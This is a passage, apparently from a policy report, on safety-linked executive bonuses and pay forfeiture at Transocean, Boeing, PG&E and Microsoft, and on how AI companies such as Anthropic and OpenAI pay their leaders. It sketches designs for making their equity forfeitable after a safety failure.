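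Boards have sensible reasons to wait. A regulator can demand documents and interview witnesses, and its findings put the company in a much stronger position if the executive sues. A board that acts early may also damage the company's defence by seeming to admit that something went wrong. But waiting means that forfeiture often depends on an outside body establishing what happened. That takes years, and meanwhile the period in which the company still holds the pay is running out.

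The four cases are not typical. Newspapers cover large sums and famous names, and banks seldom announce that they have cut a trader's bonus. Banks commonly use malus and smaller bonuses, which are less visible, though UK banks have usually spared their senior managers.

Boards also mostly take pay they have not yet paid out. Barclays took only unpaid awards, and most of what Stumpf and Tolstedt lost was equity that Wells Fargo could cancel. Albemarle and SAP also withheld unpaid compensation under the Justice Department's pilot. The $28 million clawed back from Stumpf shows that a board can recover a large sum when it has strong public backing and the payment was recent, but his case remains an exception.

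## Bonuses tied to safety in oil, aviation, power and software

Malus and clawback take pay away after a failure. Many companies also try to prevent failures by paying executives more when a safety measure improves, but choosing the right measure is hard. The worker injury rate, a common choice, can be very low in the same year as a disaster.

### Transocean's 2010 safety bonus

Transocean, an offshore drilling contractor, owned the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. On 20 April 2010 oil and gas surged up the well and exploded, killing 11 people, nine of them Transocean employees. The well leaked for almost three months. A year after the explosion, Transocean told shareholders that 2010 had been its "best year in safety performance". Barr (2011), in *Bonuses come first at Transocean*, attacked both the claim and the apology that followed.

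The SEC asked the company to justify the claim, and the reply, Transocean (2011), sets out how the bonus worked. Safety made up 25 percent of each executive's target cash bonus. Half of that depended on the injury rate:

injury rate = recordable injuries and illnesses × 200,000 / hours worked

A hundred full-time employees work about 200,000 hours in a year. An injury is recordable if it needs more than minor first aid, keeps a worker from doing part of the job, or is fatal.

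The other half depended on how serious incidents could have been. Managers scored each incident from 1, for one that could have needed minor first aid, to 30, for one that could have killed someone. The company added up the scores and adjusted the total for hours worked in the same way.

| Measure | Weight | Target | 2010 result | Payout under the formula | Final payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
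| Injury rate | 12.5% | 0.73 | 0.74 | 95.2% | 0% |
| Potential severity | 12.5% | 38.0 | 35.4 | 134.8% | 134.8% |
| Cash flow | 50% | $1.05 billion | $226 million | 0% | 0% |
| Net cost of new rigs | 10% | $685 million | $792.6 million | 0% | 0% |
| New business software | 15% | Several | Mostly at the maximum | Above target | Above target |

The chief executive, Steven Newman, recommended paying nothing for the injury rate because of the deaths, and the board's pay committee agreed. But the committee did not change the severity payout, so executives still received 67.4 percent of their target bonus for safety. They received nothing for cash flow, so in the year of the disaster they earned more for safety than for financial results.

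Overall, they received 44.8 percent of their target bonuses; the formula would have given them about 57 percent. The committee's cut reduced Newman's bonus by roughly $100,000, to $374,062. His total package was $5.8 million, according to Claims Journal's *Transocean Executives Get Safety Bonuses Despite Gulf Oil Spill Deaths* (2011). SkyTruth's *Transocean Donates Bonuses to Victim’s Families* (2011) reports that after public criticism, the executives gave their safety bonuses, about $250,000 in total, to a fund for the victims' families.

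The committee had been stricter before. It paid nothing for safety in 2008 because of fatalities, and in 2009 it cancelled the executives' entire bonuses after deaths in four regions within a short time. Transocean had reported its lowest injury rate to date in 2009, when four employees died on its rigs. So the board knew that the rate could improve while people were dying, but it kept safety at 25 percent of the bonus for 2011. In 2013 the company pleaded guilty to violating US water pollution law and agreed to pay $1.4 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

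### Why a low injury rate does not rule out a disaster

If a drilling company's staff work 40 million hours in a year, an injury rate of 0.74 means 148 recordable injuries. The rate is the same whether nine of those injuries are deaths in a blowout or sprained wrists.

The severity measure gives more weight to a death, but not enough to change the result. Over 40 million hours, a score of 35.4 corresponds to 7,080 incident points. A blowout scored as one incident adds 30 points and raises the score by 0.15. Even counting 30 points for each of the nine employees killed would raise it by only 1.35, about half the margin by which Transocean beat its target.

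Minor injuries and disasters also tend to have different causes. People slip, strain their backs and drop tools, and a company can reduce these injuries with better boots, handrails and training. A blowout happens when several safeguards against high pressure fail together. On the Deepwater Horizon, the crew misread a test of whether the well was sealed, and the device meant to shut the well in an emergency did not close it. Managers from BP and Transocean were visiting the rig that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to cost a day's work.

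BP had received a warning about this. In 2005 an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people. A panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, concluded in 2007 that BP had wrongly treated its improving injury rate as a sign that its refineries were under control. Safety engineers call the prevention of fires, explosions and leaks "process safety", to distinguish it from the "personal safety" of individual workers.

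Companies still use injury rates because injuries are frequent enough to count. With 148 expected in a year, chance alone usually moves the total by about 8 percent, so a doubling of the danger would be obvious. Disasters are too rare to reveal such a change. Suppose each of a company's 120 rigs has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a major blowout each year. The company then has an 89 percent chance of a year without one, which falls only to 79 percent if the danger doubles. A bonus for avoiding blowouts would pay out in most years either way.

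A better measure counts the failures that come before a disaster, such as small leaks and emergency equipment that fails tests or is overdue for repair. These failures are more common than disasters and share their causes. Transocean's severity score was a reasonable attempt at this, since it counted a dropped object that narrowly missed someone. But it measured how badly an incident might hurt a person, so it was poorly suited to errors such as a misread pressure test, which hurts nobody unless the well blows out.

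### How rewards for low injury counts can hide injuries

A manager can lower an injury count by preventing injuries or by not recording them. Shaw Group, a contractor at nuclear plants owned by the US government's Tennessee Valley Authority, collected more than $2.5 million in bonuses that depended partly on its safety record. Its safety manager had kept more than 80 injuries, including broken bones and torn ligaments, out of the figures. Shaw paid $6.2 million to settle the government's claims, and in 2013 a judge sentenced the manager to six and a half years in prison.

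Pressure of this kind seems to be common. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed doctors and nurses who treat workplace injuries. More than a third had faced pressure to give workers inadequate treatment to hide or play down injuries. Under US rules, an employer must record a cut closed with stitches but not one closed with a bandage.

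There is less evidence that bonuses in particular cause underreporting. In a 2012 review, the GAO found only two studies that tested whether safety rewards affected reporting, and neither found a link. Most experts it interviewed nevertheless thought that rewarding low injury rates could discourage reports. Both studies and most of the known cases also concern workers and contractors, not executives. But an executive whose bonus depends on the number of recorded injuries has a reason to pressure the people who record them.

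The greater harm may be lost information. A company that punishes people for reporting small failures will hear about fewer of them, and it needs those reports to prevent large ones.

### Boeing's bonus changes after two crashes and a lost door plug

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly forced their noses down. Boeing dismissed its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in December 2019. He forfeited unvested shares worth about $14.6 million but left with about $62 million in shares and pension benefits.

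Boeing later added operational goals, including safety and quality, to its annual bonus plan. By 2023 these goals made up 25 percent of the bonus and financial results the other 75 percent. On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that covers an unused exit, blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. Investigators found that the plane had left Boeing's factory without the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place.

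Muilenburg's successor, Dave Calhoun, declined his 2023 bonus, which had a target of about $2.8 million. His total pay for the year was still about $33 million, mostly in shares. In March 2024 Boeing raised the weight of safety and quality to 60 percent in annual bonuses for employees of its commercial aircraft division.

In 2025 Boeing replaced its divisional bonus scores with a single company-wide score covering executives and more than 100,000 other employees. The *Proxy Statement* Boeing sent shareholders before its 2026 annual meeting describes safety as one component of executives' annual bonuses. The directors on the board's safety committee advise the pay committee on which measures to use and how each executive has performed. This gives people who understand the technical risks a say in pay, which Transocean's plan apparently did not do. The single score means a sales or defence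 executive loses money when the aircraft factory does badly, but it also weakens the link between each person's work and their bonus.

Boeing can also reclaim incentive pay from an executive whose misconduct, or in some cases negligence, compromised the safety of its products, even if the company never restates its accounts. Rule 10D-1 does not require companies to have such a policy.

Boeing has since built more aircraft, and the US aviation regulator has returned some of the company's authority to certify them. It is hard to credit the bonus plan with this, because the regulator had also limited production of the 737 MAX and put more inspectors in the factories, and Boeing had hired a new chief executive.

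### PG&E and California's wildfire law

Safety measures made up half of the 2018 bonus plan at Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which supplies power to much of northern and central California. In November 2018, a worn hook on one of its old transmission lines broke and started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. PG&E paid no bonuses under the plan and filed for bankruptcy in January 2019. In August 2019, the bankruptcy judge rejected a new bonus plan, also based largely on safety, that could have paid 12 executives about $16 million.

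California responded in July 2019 with AB 1054, a law that set up a fund of about $21 billion to help utilities pay wildfire claims. The law gives extra protection to utilities that hold a safety certificate. If a certified utility's equipment starts a fire, regulators presume that the utility acted reasonably unless someone raises serious doubt about its conduct. The law also limits how much a certified utility may have to repay the fund.

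To get a certificate, a utility needs an approved plan for preventing wildfires, a board safety committee and an approved pay structure for its executives. The law sets these conditions on pay:

- Incentive pay must promote safety as a priority and depend on measurable, enforceable targets.
- New executive contracts must strictly limit guaranteed cash and make most pay depend on performance.
- A significant part of pay must depend on long-term performance, and the utility must hold it back for at least three years.

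The law also suggests denying executives all incentive pay if their utility causes a catastrophic wildfire that kills anyone, but a utility can get a certificate without adopting this rule.

AB 1054 gives shareholders a reason to care about executive pay, because a badly designed pay plan could cost the company billions of dollars in protection. It also requires a regulator to review the plan before a disaster, whereas bank boards have usually acted after one. But the regulator approves the structure of the pay, and a utility with an approved structure can still start fires. PG&E's equipment started the Zogg Fire in 2020, which killed four people, and the Dixie Fire in 2021, which burned nearly a million acres. PG&E continued to receive certificates. Southern California Edison, another large utility, held one in January 2025 when the Eaton Fire killed 19 people. The federal government has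 sued the company, alleging that its equipment started that fire.

PG&E has since based bonuses partly on how many fires its equipment starts in high-risk areas. This is a much better measure than worker injuries, because a small fire that burns out can start in the same way as one that destroys a town. PG&E reported that these fires fell by about two-thirds in 2022 on lines it had set to cut power within a fraction of a second of a fault. The settings explain the fall more directly than the bonuses do, though the bonuses may have helped persuade managers to accept the extra power cuts.

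### Microsoft's security-linked pay

In 2023 hackers linked to China broke into email accounts that Microsoft hosted for US government officials. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, concluded in April 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and had given security too little priority. The following month, Microsoft said it would tie part of its senior leaders' pay to security.

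Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked the board to reduce his cash bonus for the financial year that ended in June 2024. He received $5.2 million, about half of what he would otherwise have got. His total pay still rose by more than 60 percent to $79.1 million, because his share awards had grown. The bonus reduction equaled about 7 percent of that total.

In its 2025 financial year, Microsoft formally made security one of three categories in the part of the bonus that directors judge for themselves, alongside culture and a broad category covering products and customers. That part makes up 30 percent of Nadella's target cash bonus and 50 percent for the other top executives. Directors consider, among other things, how well an executive has reduced security risks and encouraged staff to think about them. Nadella's performance shares, which are worth far more, depend on four measures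 of revenue growth, with an adjustment for how Microsoft's shares perform against those of other large companies.

Nadella's target cash bonus was $7.5 million, so the part judged by directors was worth $2.25 million. That part paid out at 151.67 percent of target, according to Fintool's *Satya Nadella*, or about $3.4 million. This was 3.5 percent of his $96.4 million pay for the year, and only some of the $3.4 million was for security. The published score combines all three categories, so shareholders cannot tell whether he did well on security or made up for a poor security result in the other two.

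In July 2025, weeks after that financial year ended, hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software to break into hundreds of organisations, including the US agency that maintains nuclear weapons. *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Nadella's pay for the 2026 financial year fell about 6 percent to $90.6 million. The fall came from his share awards. His cash bonus rose from $9.6 million to $10.3 million, going by the figure in Rediff's *How Much Is Satya Nadella Paid?*, although Constantin reports that weak Xbox revenue pulled it down. These figures show no sign that the SharePoint attack reduced his pay.

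### The case against paying for social goals

*The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation* (2022), by Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita, criticises this kind of pay. It found that just over half of the large US companies in the S&P 100 index tied some of the chief executive's pay to environmental, social or governance (ESG) goals, a category that includes worker safety.

Critics of these bonuses object that the goals are too narrow. A company affects its workers, customers and neighbours in many ways, and a bonus can measure only a few of them. An executive will concentrate on those and may neglect the rest, so the people the bonus is meant to help could end up worse off. Critics also object that outsiders can rarely check the results. Most companies disclose too little about their targets for shareholders to know whether an executive earned the money, so a friendly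 board can easily overpay her.

Transocean disclosed its bonus formula in unusual detail, but only after the SEC pressed the company. The disclosure showed that the formula had little to do with blowouts, which makes Transocean a good example of the narrowness problem. Microsoft is a good example of the secrecy problem.

The best reply is that an executive whose whole bonus depends on profit has even more reason to neglect everything else, so leaving safety out does not make the bonus neutral. The economic theory behind the narrowness objection, which Holmström and Milgrom published in 1991, supports this reply up to a point. It implies that when a company cannot measure an important task well, it should weaken the rewards for the tasks it can measure. For a drilling company, that could mean a smaller bonus for cash flow instead of a larger one for low injury rates.

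Some evidence also suggests that these goals can work. *Corporate Governance and the Rise of Integrating Corporate Social Responsibility Criteria in Executive Compensation* (Flammer, Hong and Minor, 2019) found that large US companies that adopted such goals later had lower emissions and a higher market value. However, the companies chose to adopt the goals, so they may have been improving anyway. Emissions are also continuous and fairly easy to measure, unlike the chance of a disaster.

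For rare disasters, critics of bonuses that rise with a safety score seem to have the stronger case. Their objections are weaker against a rule that cancels pay when someone skips a required safeguard, because that rule does not reward a good score. It still depends on people reporting what went wrong.

### Few companies tie pay to AI, and fewer to its safety

The pay consultancy Pearl Meyer reviewed about 2,500 proxy statements that US public companies filed in 2026. Haggerty's *AI in Incentive Plans* reports that 58 of the companies, about 2 percent, included AI in executives' incentive pay.

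| How AI enters the pay plan | Share of the 58 | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| A separate AI measure | 12% | 7 |
| Part of a broader technology or business goal | 60% | 35 |
| Part of a judgement about the individual executive | 28% | 16 |

Haggerty does not say how many of these measures concern safety. He groups their aims into adopting AI, improving efficiency and producing business results, with no category for safety. Three of his seven examples mention governance or risk, such as one where an executive's personal goals include setting guidelines for AI use, but all three also reward using or adopting AI.

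Most of these companies use AI rather than develop it, so the review is only indirect evidence about AI developers. It does show that boards lean toward rewarding adoption when they first write AI into a pay plan. One industrial company replaced an ESG measure in its annual bonus with a measure of AI adoption worth about 5 percent. Haggerty warns that such measures can reward executives for rolling out tools that nobody uses. According to an article excerpted by Pearl Meyer, badly designed measures could also push executives to adopt AI too hastily.

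## How executives and founders of AI companies are paid

AI companies pay their leaders mostly in equity, and founders usually own nearly all of theirs outright. A company could therefore use malus to cancel a large part of a hired executive's wealth but very little of a founder's. Anthropic is the clearest example, because it had to publish its pay arrangements in October 2026 before listing its shares. OpenAI has delayed its listing to 2027, so outsiders know much less about pay there.

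### What Anthropic pays its top executives

Financial Express sets out the 2025 pay of Anthropic's chief executive, president and chief financial officer.

| 2025 pay | Dario Amodei | Daniela Amodei | Krishna Rao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | $654,167 | $654,167 | $706,250 |
| RSUs | $9.26 million | $9.26 million | – |
| Stock options | $4.03 million | $4.03 million | – |
| Other | $4.01 million | $2.46 million | $14,000 |
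| Total | $17.96 million | $16.41 million | $720,250 |

Security made up most of Dario Amodei's "other" pay and just over half of his sister's. Rao received no new equity in 2025, but when he joined in 2024, Anthropic gave him options to buy 14 million shares at a fixed price of $1.30 each. Each option is worth the difference between that price and the market price of a share.

These totals cannot include an annual cash bonus, the part of pay that Transocean, Boeing and Microsoft tie to safety measures. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options* reports that most of the executives' target pay is equity that vests over time. Anthropic says this is meant to retain its leaders and align them with long-term shareholder value.

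The awards also became worth more than the table shows. The Amodeis' 2025 RSUs were valued at $9.26 million each when Anthropic granted them. At $83 a share, the price in Anthropic's November 2026 public offering, they were worth $142.5 million.

Anthropic raised pay again in 2026. It increased the Amodeis' salaries to $1.38 million and Rao's to $1.25 million, and gave all three new options and RSUs. At $83 a share, these awards were worth about $335 million for each of the Amodeis and $228 million for Rao.

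Some of this equity vests quickly. The options that the Amodeis received in June 2025 had all vested by the end of that year. The RSUs granted with them vest in twelve equal quarterly instalments from February 2026 to November 2028. The last instalment vests about three and a half years after the grant, which is slightly shorter than the UK minimum deferral period for senior bankers.

#### What the listing changed

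Before the listing, some staff had completed the service their RSUs required and were waiting only for the registration statement to take effect. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* reports that Anthropic would have recorded $2.9 billion in RSU costs if it had listed on 30 June, which gives some idea of the amount of service completed by then.

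Until the listing, those RSUs were unvested, and a company with the right contract terms could have cancelled them without having to recover anything. An AI company that wants to use malus will therefore find it easier to start before it lists.

#### What executives keep if they leave

In October 2026 all three executives signed agreements that provide severance if Anthropic dismisses them without cause or they resign for good reason. Each of the Amodeis would receive 24 months' salary, or about $2.8 million, and Rao would receive 12 months' salary. All three would also get another 12 months of vesting on their service-based awards. The June 2025 RSUs alone would give each of the Amodeis about 572,000 extra shares, worth $47.5 million at the offer price.

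An executive dismissed for a serious safety lapse therefore still receives this extra year of vesting, unless the definition of "cause" includes such a lapse.

Rao has further protection if another company buys Anthropic. All his unvested equity can vest at once if he loses his job around the time of the deal, or if the deal would cancel his awards without compensation. Financial Express reports that Anthropic valued this protection at about $134 million at the end of 2025, when it put its share price at $17.66.

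### How much of a founder's wealth is unvested

Anthropic's seven founders own almost identical stakes because the company pays them on a principle of parity (Gerut, 2026). According to Financial Express, Dario Amodei held about 237.3 million shares after the listing, including 639,500 RSUs and 2,185,400 options due to vest by late November 2026.

His unvested equity is whatever remains from his 2025 and 2026 awards:

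unvested RSUs = 4,628,440 − 639,500 = 3,988,940

unvested options = 2,423,990 − 2,185,400 = 238,590

At $83 a share, the RSUs are worth $331 million. The options are worth about $16 million after subtracting the $17.66 he must pay for each share. The same method gives a very different result for Rao, who joined three years after the company began.

| Value at $83 a share | Dario Amodei | Krishna Rao |
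|---|---|---|
| Shares he owns and vested awards | $19.7 billion | about $0.8 billion |
| Unvested awards | $0.35 billion | about $0.6 billion |
| Unvested part of the total | 1.7% | about 44% |

The company could use malus to cancel almost half of Rao's stake and less than 2% of Amodei's. Rao could lose more money than Amodei, although Amodei's stake is about 15 times as large.

The unvested awards a board can cancel are small compared with what a founder gains or loses from ordinary movements in the share price. If releasing a model early raised Anthropic's shares by 2 percent, Amodei would gain almost $400 million, more than he would lose if the board cancelled all his unvested awards. According to onvista's *Anthropic* (2026), the shares closed at $97.17 on their first day and had fallen to about $73 by 27 November. That fall cost him about $5.7 billion on paper, or 16 times the value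 of his unvested awards.

This comparison covers only money, and founders may care more about their company's purpose or their own reputation.

#### Most of the unvested equity belongs to staff

Anthropic's employees and other service providers held 1.03 billion RSUs on 30 September 2026. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* reports that the holders had not met the service condition by the listing date. At $83 a share, these RSUs are worth about $85 billion, or $16 million for each of the company's 5,300 employees. If the other five founders have the same awards as the Amodeis, the seven founders together hold less than 3 percent of these RSUs.

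A malus policy covering all unvested equity would therefore put much more of the staff's money at risk than the founders'. Many of these employees have no say over whether the company releases a model. The amount at risk would also shrink fairly quickly. Anthropic expects to record the cost of its outstanding RSUs over an average of about 2.1 years, which suggests that much of the equity will vest well before anyone discovers a problem that develops slowly.

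### Selling shares before and after the listing

In 2025, before the listing, Anthropic offered to buy back shares from current and former employees who had worked there for at least two years. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reports that each could sell up to 20 percent of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million, at a price that valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion. The buyback totaled several hundred million dollars. Anthropic counted $1.15 million from it in each of the Amodeis' pay for the year.

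Sloan reports in *Anthropic founders' combined wealth jumps to $166 bn after record IPO* that both of them also took part in another tender offer in April 2026. Each founder then sold about $280 million of shares in the listing, while Rao sold none. The $280 million was only 1.4 percent of each founder's stake, but about four-fifths of what Amodei still has unvested.

#### Lock-ups

When a company lists, existing shareholders usually promise the banks running the listing not to sell for a fixed period, known as a lock-up. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic's lock-up lasts up to 180 days for most holders and up to 365 days for the founders and anyone else with more than 0.5 percent. Employees other than founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings from the first day.

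More shares become available in stages. Several releases follow the company's financial results, and the founders can sell some of their shares after the results for the first quarter of 2027, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). Onvista expects the largest increase in tradable shares then.

A lock-up is somewhat like the holding period on a banker's shares, but its purpose is to prevent heavy selling from pushing down the share price of a newly listed company. It gives the company no right to take the shares back, and it is much shorter than the five-year wait at Bear Stearns and Lehman.

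#### The founders' charitable pledges

All seven Anthropic founders have pledged 80 percent of their equity in the company to charity. Sloan reports that the pledges are voluntary and that the founders can revoke them. Amodei can also vote 4.6 million shares that belong to donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose donors recommend where the money goes.

The pledges do not solve the incentive problem. If a founder will give away 80 percent of whatever he has, his personal gain from a higher share price falls by 80 percent, but so does his personal loss from malus, so the balance between them stays the same. If he also cares a great deal about how much he can give away, the pledge hardly weakens his reason to raise the share price.

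Donations could also complicate clawback, since the company cannot cancel shares that now belong to a charity. It would have to recover their value from the founder's remaining wealth, and the contract would need to provide for this.

### OpenAI's move from capped profits to ordinary shares

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with no shares to give its staff. In 2019 it set up a company under the nonprofit's control that could raise money from investors, but it limited how much they and its employees could receive. For the first investors, the limit was 100 times what they put in:

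most an investor could receive = 100 × amount invested

Someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples for later investors.

OpenAI employees received profit participation units instead of shares. Each unit entitled its holder to part of the company's future profits, up to a limit, and employees earned their units over several years, as with RSUs. OpenAI was not distributing profits, so the units were valuable mainly because investors would buy them.

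In principle, a cap on profits makes a reckless release less tempting by limiting what an executive gains from it. But the cap matters only to people close to the limit. An employee whose units had reached it would gain nothing from a further rise in OpenAI's value, while one whose units could still grow tenfold would have much the same incentives as an ordinary shareholder. The cap was also the same however carefully an employee acted.

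#### Staff share sales

Employees had several chances to sell equity at rapidly rising prices while the cap was in place. A sale led by the investment firm Thrive Capital in early 2024 valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Late that year the Japanese investor SoftBank bought about $1.5 billion of staff equity at a valuation of $157 billion. In October 2025 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion at a valuation of $500 billion, although OpenAI had approved sales of more than $10 billion.

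These sales show how quickly the amount at stake can change. An employee who kept her units from early 2024 to October 2025 may have seen their value rise almost sixfold, before accounting for dilution from new units.

#### The end of the cap

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI completed a recapitalisation that turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. Investors and employees now hold ordinary stock with no limit on its value. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent.

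The change made it easier for OpenAI to raise money and eventually list its shares. It also removed the cap, which was the only feature of its equity that limited how much staff could gain from commercial success. The Foundation still benefits if the company grows, but now as a shareholder like the others, instead of receiving whatever exceeds the cap.

#### Sam Altman's position

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, received no equity in the recapitalisation. He told the US Senate in 2023 that he owned none and that OpenAI paid him enough for health insurance. His reported pay from the nonprofit that year was about $76,000. If OpenAI has given him shares since the recapitalisation, the registration statement for its listing would have to disclose them.

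Without equity, Altman would have little to lose from malus, and he would gain less directly than other chief executives if OpenAI released a model too early. He still has financial interests, because he is rich from other investments, some in companies that do business with OpenAI. A forfeiture policy limited to OpenAI shares would not affect those investments.

### Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

The large technology companies that develop AI often make big executive awards depend on the company's market value. This makes the awards more likely to fall under US clawback law, but it also gives executives a stronger reason to take risks.

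Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, received $10.9 million in 2025, including $8.8 million for security. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei made $18 million in 2025* also gives a figure of $213.9 million for what US rules call "compensation actually paid", which despite its name includes changes in the value of unvested shares. Pichai did not found the company, so like Rao he has a lot of unvested equity to which malus could apply.

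In 2022 Alphabet gave its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, performance shares with a target value of $126 million. The number of shares he would receive, from zero to twice the target, depended on how Alphabet's share returns compared with those of other large US companies. Unlike Anthropic's RSUs, such awards fall under Rule 10D-1, the SEC's clawback rule.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, takes a salary of $1 and no share awards, so Meta would have almost nothing to cancel under a malus clause. Meta has given other senior executives stock options that depend on very large increases in its market value.

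SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI and listed its shares in June 2026, paid Elon Musk $54,080 in 2025. It has also promised him shares with extra votes if it settles a million people on Mars and its market value reaches $7.5 trillion, more than four times its value when it listed.

Targets like these could make malus less effective, as a high target did in the Bank of England experiment. The comparison is loose because people like Musk already own a fortune in shares, which would lose value if a gamble failed.

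Annual pay is a poor guide to any of these founders' incentives. Courtney Yu of the pay data firm Equilar told Mint that founder chief executives can live off the equity they already own and typically take little annual pay. A policy that covers only new awards would leave out most of what these founders have at stake.

### What existing policies let companies take back

Anthropic's clawback policy lets it recover pay after a restatement. The company also bans executives from hedging their shares or using them as security for loans, and limits their trading to set periods each quarter. The hedging ban, like the one for UK bankers, would help a forfeiture scheme.

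Financial Express's account of Anthropic's policy mentions no trigger for a safety failure. OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX also have no publicly known policy that forfeits pay specifically for an AI safety failure. However, a company's equity plan can contain broader terms than a summary of its clawback policy suggests. For example, a plan might let directors cancel awards for serious misconduct, which could include a deliberate breach of the company's safety framework.

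#### Losing votes for joining a competitor

Anthropic has one unusual forfeiture rule. Its Class E stock, which the company created for employees other than the founders, lets its holders vote on a few matters. An employee who joins a competitor loses this stock, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

The stock has no financial value, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so an employee who loses it gives up only her votes. Still, the rule shows that the company can attach a conduct condition to employees' stock and describe it publicly before selling shares.

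#### OpenAI's threat to cancel vested equity

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees could lose their vested units if they refused to sign an agreement that included a promise not to criticise the company. Company documents also let OpenAI exclude former employees from tender offers, which would have left them unable to sell their units.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He expected to give up equity that made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. After reports about the terms, Altman apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from their promises not to criticise it.

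This is an awkward precedent for advocates of clawback at AI companies. The threat was large enough to influence people, and it applied to employees who might have warned the public about safety. Staff who remember it have good reason to distrust a new policy that lets the company decide, with few limits, who should lose equity.

### Competition for researchers

Employees at AI companies can often leave for a competitor that would pay them as much or more. In June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer replied that only a few senior people had received offers that large, and that the offers were more complicated than a signing bonus. Meta hired several prominent researchers from OpenAI that summer.

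Dario Amodei said in 2025 that Anthropic would not raise individual employees' pay to match Meta's offers, because this would be unfair to colleagues at the same level. A company can therefore resist some of the pressure to match rivals' offers, especially if its staff believe in its work. Anthropic's shares were also rising fast, so its employees sacrificed little by staying.

The competition has also made equity vest sooner. At technology companies, new employees traditionally had to work for a year before any of their equity vested. OpenAI shortened the wait to six months in 2025 and abolished it for new employees that December, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. Each change reduced the amount of unvested equity that malus could cancel.

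#### What a forfeiture policy would cost one company

Employees would want something in return for accepting the risk of forfeiture. If they see a 5 percent chance of losing an award for reasons outside their control, a $16 million award is worth $15.2 million to someone who is indifferent to risk. The company would have to offer about $16.8 million to match a competitor's $16 million award that carries no risk of forfeiture.

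If Anthropic did this for all $85 billion of its unvested RSUs, the extra cost would be about $4.5 billion. If it did this only for 50 people who help decide on releases, and they had average holdings, the extra cost would be about $42 million. The company could afford to cover a small group, but competitors might most want to hire those same people. Silicon Valley Bank's board didn't cut pay because it feared losing such people.

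A competitor can also remove the threat of forfeiture by promising to replace whatever an employee loses. AI companies face no equivalent of the UK rules on buy-outs. California, where many of them are based, bans most contracts that prevent employees from joining a competitor.

Founders are much less likely to leave for another company, because their wealth and influence come from the one they started. Competition for staff is therefore a weak reason to exempt them.

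AI companies could avoid undercutting one another by all adopting the same terms, but US antitrust law can treat agreements between employers about pay as a crime. In 2010 the Justice Department sued Google, Apple, Intel and three other companies for agreeing not to recruit one another's staff, and four of them later paid $415 million to settle a case brought by employees. A law could impose the same terms on every developer without that risk, and could also cover the awards a new employer uses to replace forfeited pay.

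## Ways to make AI company equity forfeitable

A company that wants executives to lose equity after a safety failure must decide which shares to put at risk and for how long. The five designs below are original to this report, but each adapts a tool that companies or regulators have used. All need a defined trigger, such as a deliberate breach of the company's safety framework.

### A safety condition on RSU vesting

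The simplest design adds a second condition to new RSUs. Besides completing her service, the holder must not be responsible for a trigger. Anthropic's RSUs already had a second condition, tied to its listing, so there is precedent for adding one.

The timing of the company's check for lapses matters most. If it checks on each quarterly vesting date, most lapses will not have come to light. It would be better for each instalment to vest three years after the executive completes the service for it. Once the scheme had run for three years, an executive who earns $10 million of RSUs a year would always have about $30 million at risk. She would owe no income tax until she received the shares, so nobody would have to reverse a tax payment after a forfeiture.

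This design covers anyone who accepts a new grant, including hired executives and senior researchers. It does not cover shares they already own, and the company would need their consent to add it to existing grants. It could also conflict with severance terms. For example, Anthropic's chief financial officer can have all his unvested equity vest at once in some takeovers, so the company would have to write into the contract that the safety condition still applies.

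### A holding period after vesting

Here the executive owns her shares but cannot sell them for, say, three years. Anthropic's lock-up shows that a company can restrict share sales on a large scale. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* reports that the prospectus allowed existing holders to sell up to 316 million shares on the first trading day and roughly 1.6 billion within 76 days, with later share releases tied to financial results. A lock-up meant to promote safety would need to last longer, but only for people who help decide on model releases.

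A holding period can cover founders' vested shares if the founders agree to it. Anthropic's founders accepted a lock-up of up to a year, longer than most other holders', as part of a listing that made their shares much easier to sell.

A holding period alone, though, doesn't make shares forfeitable. The executive loses money only if the share price falls, and it may not fall if the people harmed are outside the company. The contract would also have to let the company cancel shares during the holding period, and cancelling them counts as clawback.

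Tax also reduces the amount at risk. A highly paid Californian owes roughly half the value of her RSUs in tax when they vest, and she usually pays by giving up shares. If $10 million vests each year, a three-year holding period puts about $15 million at risk, half as much as the delayed vesting described above.

### Escrow for tender-offer proceeds

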